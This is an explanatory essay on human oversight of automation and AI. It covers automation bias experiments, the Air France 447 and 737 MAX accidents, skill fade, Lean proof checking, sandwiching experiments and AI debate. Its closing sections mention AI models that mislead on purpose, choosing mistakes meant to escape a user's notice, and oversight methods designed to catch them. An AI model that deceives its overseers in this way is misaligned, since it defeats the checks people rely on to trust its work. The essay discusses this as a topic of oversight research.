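In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the human overseers made the results worse by about nine percentage points. We can calculate from the averages that they overrode between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and the overseers caught 58% of the errors. Their control was much more than nominal, but someone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer.

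Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It didn't help overall, and in the final block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers were still about as accurate as before, but they then gave up reasonable judgements in favour of the faulty AI's answers. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI.

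The experiment has limits. The decline was much steeper than most real malfunctions would be, and it always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. In the final block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue, so we can't tell how much of the final result came from the mismatch. The mismatch probably didn't simply confuse people, because unassisted accuracy on the same material didn't fall significantly. Schlicker and colleagues point out that fatigue and time pressure could make the task harder in a real clinic.

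### Is it really complacency?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and colleagues have called complacency a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. For example, an investigator finds that a pilot missed a warning, concludes that she was complacent, and then cites her complacency as the reason she missed it. No evidence could prove the investigator wrong. The American incident scheme's definition is open to this criticism because it starts with "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance", and an incident report can't measure self-satisfaction.

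Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection in 2000. A person with several jobs *should* look less often at the part that rarely fails, and will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. Here is a simple model of their point. Each glance at the automation costs the operator 1 in lost time for other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs 10. If there are λ failures an hour and she looks every T minutes, a failure waits T/2 minutes on average before she sees it. Her cost per hour is

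60/T + 10λ × T/2

which is lowest when T = √(12/λ). With one failure an hour, she should look about every three and a half minutes. With one failure in 100 hours, she should look every 35 minutes, and will typically leave a failure unnoticed for 17 minutes. An investigator who saw only those 17 minutes would probably call her complacent.

In the model, damage builds up steadily. If instead everything is lost five minutes after a failure, checking every 35 minutes will catch only one failure in seven before then. More frequent checks might not be worthwhile, in which case an alarm or an automatic limit would protect the principal better than advice to be more vigilant.

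The best reply to Dekker and colleagues is to measure checking separately from its consequences. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. They recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. People checked too little even while the aid was right. When it later gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked least. With this measure, researchers can observe complacency before anything goes wrong, and they could also find that there is none.

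Moray and Inagaki's objection is harder to dismiss. Reading everything needed to verify a diagnosis isn't always worth the time, and nobody in a laboratory suffers when a simulated engine fails. The 82% detection rate in the 1993 experiment shows that people could monitor well while doing two other jobs, so 33% wasn't the limit of human ability, but it doesn't show how often they should have looked. Whether people missed failures through complacency or through a reasonable choice about where to look matters less to a principal than to a psychologist, because the failure goes undetected either way. But the principal does need to know the reason when she decides whether to blame the watcher or change the job.

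### Too much distrust

People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently gained little from a system that could have helped them a lot.

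Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, received advice and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion.

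The 45% figure is weak evidence of distrust, because people may stick to an answer out of confidence, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The count also seems to have a problem. The paper describes it as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number of easy trials with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% ≈ 519). If the count includes all of those trials, many of the apparent rejections came from people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice.

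The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, since it remained after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military training may explain this, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose West Point may differ in other ways.

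People's stated opinions of machines can also be a poor guide to their behavior. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct. The fair grade was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI system had.

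When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI corrected it less. Their final grades were 1.58 points from the fair one on average, compared with 1.38 for teachers who thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference. The teachers didn't show greater distrust of AI in either case, even though they said on average that they were somewhat unwilling to let it grade students.

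Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human's in both situations. The simpler finding does not depend on this explanation, and it is notable because counting the correct answers required no expertise.

Other experiments also find no general preference for humans. In the preregistered study *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people didn't systematically favour human answers to economic questions over an algorithm's. The same overseer can trust a machine too much on one case and too little on the next, as Schlicker's participants did when they overrode a good AI and followed a bad one. Telling her to be more sceptical would make her catch more of the machine's errors but also override more of its correct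 answers, so she needs some way to tell which answers to trust.

### What helps a person keep watch

The 1993 experiment directly supports giving people fewer competing tasks, since they caught nearly every failure when monitoring was all they had to do. Employers will like this remedy least, because they often automate a job so that one person can do several. However, Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Short shifts may help, and so may briefly returning the task to the person. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control improved people's detection of automation failures afterwards. The practice may also help them keep their manual skill.

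Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience rare failures of an automated aid during training. These people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Airports go further by inserting images of fictional weapons into baggage scans during ordinary work. This is useful because people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

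Planted failures also let an organisation measure how well its watchers catch errors. Watchers may learn to recognise the planted cases, so these need to resemble real failures. An organisation should use them only where someone can withdraw them before they do harm. A hospital can slip an old scan with a known error into a radiologist's queue, but an airline should plant engine faults only in a simulator.

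In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, 93% of people who had been warned about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been warned. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong didn't differ significantly. A warning can make people look for errors without making them good at finding them. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

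Evidence is mixed on cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept AI advice. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit. Perhaps making an initial judgement reduces overreliance only if people have some reason to stand by it afterwards. A hospital could ask doctors who change their answers to write down what they heard or saw that changed their minds, though these experiments didn't test that.

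**Displays of evidence and uncertainty.** Wickens describes a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to avoid collisions. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in another's path. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes in profile, and the failure hurt their performance much less than that of the others. The display also slightly improved routine performance.

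The profile view helped because it showed the facts behind the recommendation. Showing the system's own confidence is riskier because the figures can be wrong. In a 2006 flight simulation by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots who saw continually updated confidence figures for an icing-detection aid made better use of its advice. But a faulty heart-sound system could show 96% confidence beside every wrong answer, and a doctor who already doubted her own judgment would probably doubt it more.

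**Statistical monitoring by the organisation.** One doctor may see too few cases to notice that a system is getting worse. If she has no test result to settle who is right, all she can observe is how often it disagrees with her. Say she is right 75% of the time without help, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If a is the AI's accuracy, they disagree in a share of cases equal to

0.25a + 0.75(1 − a)

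The table uses the same sample-size formula and the same chances of error as the earlier comparison of surgeons.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in 10 cases | Cases needed to detect a fall from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | – |
| 85% | 3.3 | about 2,100 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 62 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 35 |
| 0% | 7.5 | 7 |

When the heart-sound system's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, a participant like this would have seen only one or two more disagreements in ten cases, so missing the change is little evidence of laziness. Failing to notice the problem in the last block is harder to excuse, because most of the AI's answers would have contradicted her own. A doctor with ten such patients a day would need about 210 working days to detect a fall to 85%, while a group of hospitals with 200 patients a day could detect it in 11.

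Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions across many patients. A hospital that wants to monitor disagreements between doctors and the AI needs a record of what its doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing would provide that record, so it could be worth having even if it doesn't improve the doctor's decision at the time. The hospital should also compare the AI's answers with later test results wherever it can, because disagreements may rise for reasons other than a malfunction, such as a new group of less experienced doctors.

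Sánchez gives an example of what people can miss in routine use. Hospitals were already using a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it on patients' records. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the researchers picked one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk only 63% of the time. Doctors could recognise some individual mistakes, but only a count across thousands of patients could show how poor the model was. Such a count gives a hospital grounds to switch a system off, but the doctor on duty can't use it to work out which of that morning's answers was wrong.

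## Taking over from an autopilot, and keeping the skill to do it

A hospital that stops trusting its sepsis model can switch it off and work as it did before, but a pilot who switches off a faulty autopilot has to fly the aircraft herself immediately. Aircraft designers count on pilots being able to do this, and sometimes leave out other safeguards because of it.

### What a takeover requires

To take over successfully, a pilot must:

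1. notice that something has gone wrong;
2. understand what the aircraft is doing;
3. have a way of overriding the automation that works;
4. have enough time to use it;
5. have the skill to fly the aircraft afterwards.

If any one of these five requirements is missing, she can't prevent the accident however careful she is, and she controls that kind of failure in name only. Even if each requirement is 90% likely to be met once the earlier ones are, she will succeed in only about 59% of takeovers (0.9⁵).

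People often don't notice when automation fails silently. In the accidents below, though, the crews knew within seconds that something was wrong, and their difficulties were with later items on the list.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives this sequence:

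| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns, and the warning soon stops |
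| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot mostly held the nose up. By the time the captain came back to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The crew had a working override, because they already had control of the aircraft. Even without the autopilot, the flight computers kept it close to level, so at first the co-pilot only had to make moderate control movements, mainly to stop it rolling.

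The crew didn't understand the situation. No one survived to explain, but the BEA suggests that the co-pilot may have thought he was flying too fast. A guidance display was showing commands to raise the nose. He may also have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall. In an A330's normal mode, the computers prevent stalls, but this protection had been lost along with the speed readings.

The stall warning was misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speeds became valid and the warning came back.

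The co-pilots' training hadn't prepared them for this. They had practised stalls only at low altitude and when they knew one was coming, and they had not practised flying by hand at high altitude.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand, so they couldn't stop it by switching off the autopilot. They could counter it with the switches that adjust the aircraft's trim (the setting of the tail surface that keeps the nose up or down), but it would start again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to cut the electric power to the trim with two other switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

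The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew find the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several faults afterwards but didn't mention the switches.

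The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it, but the crew failed to take over from the software. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer without telling him how much trim he had been adding. The first officer added less, and the aircraft crashed about a minute later, killing all 189 people on board.

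Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered a change to the flight manual telling pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently did so after MCAS had acted twice. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes what followed. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. The first officer tried the hand-operated trim wheel and said it wasn't working. About half a minute before the aircraft crashed, the crew seem to have restored the power so they could raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people on board died.

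All four crews noticed that something was wrong. They differed on the other requirements:

| Flight | Understanding | Working override | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | No | Yes | About two minutes | Untrained for high altitude |
| Lion Air, 28 October (landed safely) | Enough to find the switches | Yes | Enough | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | No | Yes, but the crew didn't find it | Several minutes | More evident in the captain than the first officer |
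| Ethiopian 302 | Apparently | Only partly | Too little by then | Unclear |

The Ethiopian crew had information that the crew of Lion Air 610 lacked, but they still crashed. An override that works in the first few seconds may not work a minute later.

### The assumed reaction time

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would deal with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts the figure at four seconds. Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

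On flight 610, the first push moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The captain could generally hold his altitude while the trim stayed above 5. If the trim moved at a steady rate, it would have been at 5.4 after three seconds and 4.3 after eight, so the extra five seconds would have taken it below that level.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to react. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that they never properly resolved the question. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries later looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

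The simulator tests were also much easier than the real flights. The NTSB found that Boeing had moved the trim without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it to move. On those flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of these problems to deal with first.

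Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it classed the hazard as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic". At that rating, MCAS didn't need a second sensor to check the first, so the pilots, without being told, were in effect the sensor's backup.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", explains why the last requirement, skill, is hard to keep. People lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when she has to take over. She also takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

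Understanding also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that some industrial operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the co-pilots of Air France 447 had to do it in seconds. She also warned that the first people to supervise automation had learned to do the job by hand, but their successors wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training.

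The co-pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each, he had less than three hours of manual practice, under 1% of his flying time.

Automation can make flying safer overall even when it leaves pilots less able to take over. Suppose an old autopilot hands over to the pilots 100 times in a million flights, and they mishandle 10% of these takeovers, causing ten crashes. A better autopilot hands over only ten times in a million flights, but the pilots are out of practice and mishandle 30%, causing three crashes. The pilots are three times as likely to mishandle a takeover, but the passengers are still much safer. An investigator who looked only at the crashes would see the pilots' loss of skill but miss the crashes that the better autopilot prevented.

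### Which skills fade?

In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, introduced instrument failures and graded the pilots' performance. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Without the computer's help, they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. They usually noticed when an instrument looked wrong but were poor at working out why.

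Casner compares hand-flying to riding a bike, which people rarely forget how to do. This suggests that Bainbridge's warning applies more to reasoning than to handling. But the study was small, and it didn't measure the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The Air France 447 crash fits this pattern only partly, because the crew misread the situation but the co-pilot also handled the aircraft roughly.

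In 2013, a working group of American regulators and industry experts reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, along with other flight data. It found weaknesses in manual flying, including just after pilots take over from the automation. We can't judge from accident reviews how common these weaknesses are, because crews that take over smoothly don't appear in them.

The best-known evidence from medicine is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors used the AI for only some colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of patients in the three months after it arrived, down from 28.4% in the three months before.

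The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and losing so much skill in three months would be alarming. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before, although most trials have found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI.

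A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work unaided. The 2026 literature relies mostly on reviews. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite a review that found doctors did worse when they lost their AI support. They also treat a fall in unaided adenoma detection as consistent with fading skill. Citing such a result again doesn't replicate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* concludes more cautiously that the loss of manual skill through AI is plausible in heart surgery but not established.

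Trainees may face a different problem, which is never acquiring the skill in the first place. Vaishya and Vaish describe a young surgeon who gets a diagnosis and a treatment plan from AI for every fracture. She may become good at checking answers without learning to produce her own, much like Bainbridge's second generation of operators.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone does the reverse, absorbing the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France 447.

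The term fits the Lion Air crew better than the Air France crew, who could have saved the aircraft with the controls and warnings they had, though their training and the displays made it harder. The Lion Air pilots faced a system that Boeing hadn't told them about, and the safety case relied on a response time that no study supported.

Others argue that somebody has to be responsible, and that people take more care when they know they are. Vaishya and Vaish insist that a surgeon who follows bad AI advice remains responsible for the operation. There is some experimental support for the second claim. In another 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

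The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, gives some support to both views. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she might well have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors didn't charge the company.

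Holding a person responsible can make her check more often or practise more, but it can't give her information that the manufacturer left out or another five seconds to react. It makes more sense to hold responsible whoever could have supplied what was missing. Boeing was mainly responsible for the Lion Air crew's lack of understanding, and the FAA was responsible for checking Boeing's assumptions. A driver who has the time and information to intervene but watches television is responsible for her own inattention.

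### Keeping pilots in practice

The simplest remedy is to have pilots fly by hand more often, and the FAA encourages airlines to let them do so in suitable conditions. However, a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day mostly practises manual control, the skill that Casner found lasts best. To practise reasoning, she could work out the aircraft's position and next turn herself, then compare her answer with the computer's. Vaishya and Vaish propose similar "AI-off" exercises for surgeons, in which trainees commit to a diagnosis and a plan before they see the AI's.

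Simulators let crews practise handling failures that would be too dangerous to create in flight. In 2014, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards, added training in recovering from unusual flight conditions. Since 2019, the FAA has required American airline pilots to practise full stalls and flying by hand without reliable speed readings.

But BEA points out that crews in training usually know which failure is coming. The Air France pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings within the previous year and still didn't connect the exercise with what was happening to them. Instructors should therefore vary the failures and sometimes introduce them without warning when a crew expects a routine session. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends that surgeons rehearse with wrong prompts from the AI,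 corrupted data and equipment failures.

Better displays could help pilots understand what is happening, which practice alone may not fix. After the MAX accidents, the NTSB recommended systems that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts go off at once. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods to test manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond. A manufacturer could start by simulating the whole failure, including the alarms, for crews who don't expect it. If half of them take ten seconds to respond, the manufacturer shouldn't design the aircraft on the assumption that pilots will respond in three.

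### Taking the decision away from the pilot

An automatic protection that pilots can't override doesn't depend on their skill. In normal mode, a pilot can't stall an A330 however hard he pulls back on the stick. But the protection depends on sensors, as the autopilot does. Air France 447 lost the protection when its pilots needed it, and they may have kept trusting it afterwards.

MCAS shows what can happen when automation has too much power over an aircraft. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation. It had limited power to lower the nose, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick, as most people would do anyway. Boeing redesigned the 737 MAX's MCAS along similar lines before the FAA let the aircraft fly again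 in November 2020. Like a cap on a trading algorithm's orders, these limits make a fault survivable even if nobody diagnoses it in time.

Designers can also do without the human fallback if the machine has somewhere safe to go. A driverless taxi can usually pull over when it meets a situation it can't handle. Under UN rules for automated lane keeping, a car normally gives its driver at least ten seconds' warning to take over, then stops if the driver doesn't respond. Some small aircraft can find an airport and land themselves at the push of a button. In December 2025, one such system landed a twin-engined Beechcraft near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, the first time one had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

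Airliner manufacturers have proposed leaving only one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The pilot on duty might fall asleep or become ill, and would have nobody to catch her mistakes. The resting pilot might need time to wake up fully before he could help.

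Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls. The second noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. This didn't prevent the crash, but a pilot flying alone would have had no such prompt. The captain returned to the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he hadn't seen how the trouble began and never identified the stall.

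## Turning expert work into something a layperson can check

A captain who returns to a falling aircraft has seconds to work out what is wrong, but a principal with more time can ask for the work in a form that she can check without redoing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take 23 trial divisions, one for each prime number up to 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and she can do it without knowing whether the source of the numbers is competent or honest.

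Some claims are harder to check, such as the claim that no such pair exists for 8,053. The person making it has no factors to show, so the listener must do the divisions herself, trust him or ask for more elaborate evidence. Similarly, a programmer can show that software has a security hole by breaking in, but no single demonstration can show that it has none. Experts who report that everything is fine are therefore often harder to check than experts who report a problem.

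### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that other specialists can fill in, so only specialists can check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

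Lean is a programming language in which an author writes out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. The author can find the steps by any method, including an AI system that often makes mistakes, because the kernel rejects mistaken steps.

The reader then has to trust Lean's kernel instead of the author. The kernel is short enough for outsiders to examine, and she can run the proof through a second checker written by other people. She should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, since an author could otherwise assume what he was supposed to prove.

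On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and they had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It implies, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for brief moments. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced both versions on 26 October. Few people could referee the prose version, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the Lean version. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

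People can have a certificate for a proof without understanding the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem he had wanted to prove since publishing a weaker version in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Mathematicians need that understanding to use the same method on another problem, although a principal who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can do without it.

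### Does the statement say what people meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what mathematicians mean by the local smoothing conjecture. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about another of the October results, which refuted a well-known assumption about how hard some computing problems are. People still have to read the formal statement to check that it has the intended meaning.

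Authors can easily get a statement slightly wrong. If an author tells Lean that 3 and 5 are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), then 3 − 5 is 0, because that system has no negative numbers. An author who forgets this can prove a formula that looks familiar but means something different. A mistaken definition can be worse. If an author accidentally defined "wave" so that only perfectly flat water qualified, a theorem about how all waves focus would be easy to prove but worthless.

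Even a correct formal statement may not be the one people cared about. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians soon noticed that the wording it had used, from Erdős's own papers, made the problem much easier than a version he had published with colleagues. The proof was valid, but the harder problem was still open.

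A certificate may also cover only part of what an author claims. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and a reader needs more than this certificate to rely on that claim.

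The same method works for some software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of program code, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. But many disasters start with errors in the specification, which this kind of proof doesn't catch. On both fatal 737 MAX flights, the MCAS software lowered the nose because its one sensor showed too steep an angle, as it was specified to do. A proof checker could have certified that the software met that specification.

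Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a whole proof, and several experts can do it independently. It is safest if someone other than the prover writes the statement, before anyone knows which version will be easiest to prove. That person can also test the definitions on familiar cases, and would soon notice if, for example, an ordinary ripple didn't count as a wave.

### Sandwiching non-experts between experts and AI

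Nobody can formally define what makes a good diagnosis or a sensible business plan. Researchers have tested whether AI can help non-experts judge such work competently. AI developers want to know because, as Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains, if models produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very hard to tell whether they are doing what their developers intended.

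An experiment on whether laypeople can check expert work needs someone who knows the right answers to score the results. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where an AI model is potentially better than non-experts and experts can still judge the results. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score those answers. For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then grade the advice.

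One way to express the result is the share of the gap that the help closes:

(score with help − score without help) / (experts' score − score without help)

If non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with help, and experts score 90%, the help has closed half the gap.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts they had too little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone or people without it. Unlike the heart-sound overseers, who made a good system's results worse, these participants improved on the model's results, evidently by catching some of its errors.

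Sandwiching can't directly test the situation it is meant to prepare for, in which no expert knows the answer. A method that works while doctors can still grade the advice may fail once the model knows more than the doctors. The results also depend on whether the model in the experiment is trying to mislead anyone, because honest mistakes are easier to catch than mistakes chosen to escape the user's notice.

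### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to catch an expert who misleads on purpose. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The three researchers hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

Addition shows how this could work. Suppose one AI claims to know the total of a million numbers, and the judge has time for only a few sums:

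1. The first AI splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the claimed total.
2. The second AI says which subtotal is wrong.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half until one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, this takes 20 rounds. If the original total was wrong, at least one subtotal in every round must also be wrong, so an honest critic always has a wrong subtotal to point to. If the total was right, an honest defender can give correct subtotals in every round. To settle a dispute about a million numbers, the judge only has to do 20 additions and check one number against the list.

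The method needs a critic who can find the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments with so many steps that neither side can tell where the mistake is, even if the honest AI knows that the conclusion is false. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a revised form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that small errors in the debaters' estimates don't change the final answer much.

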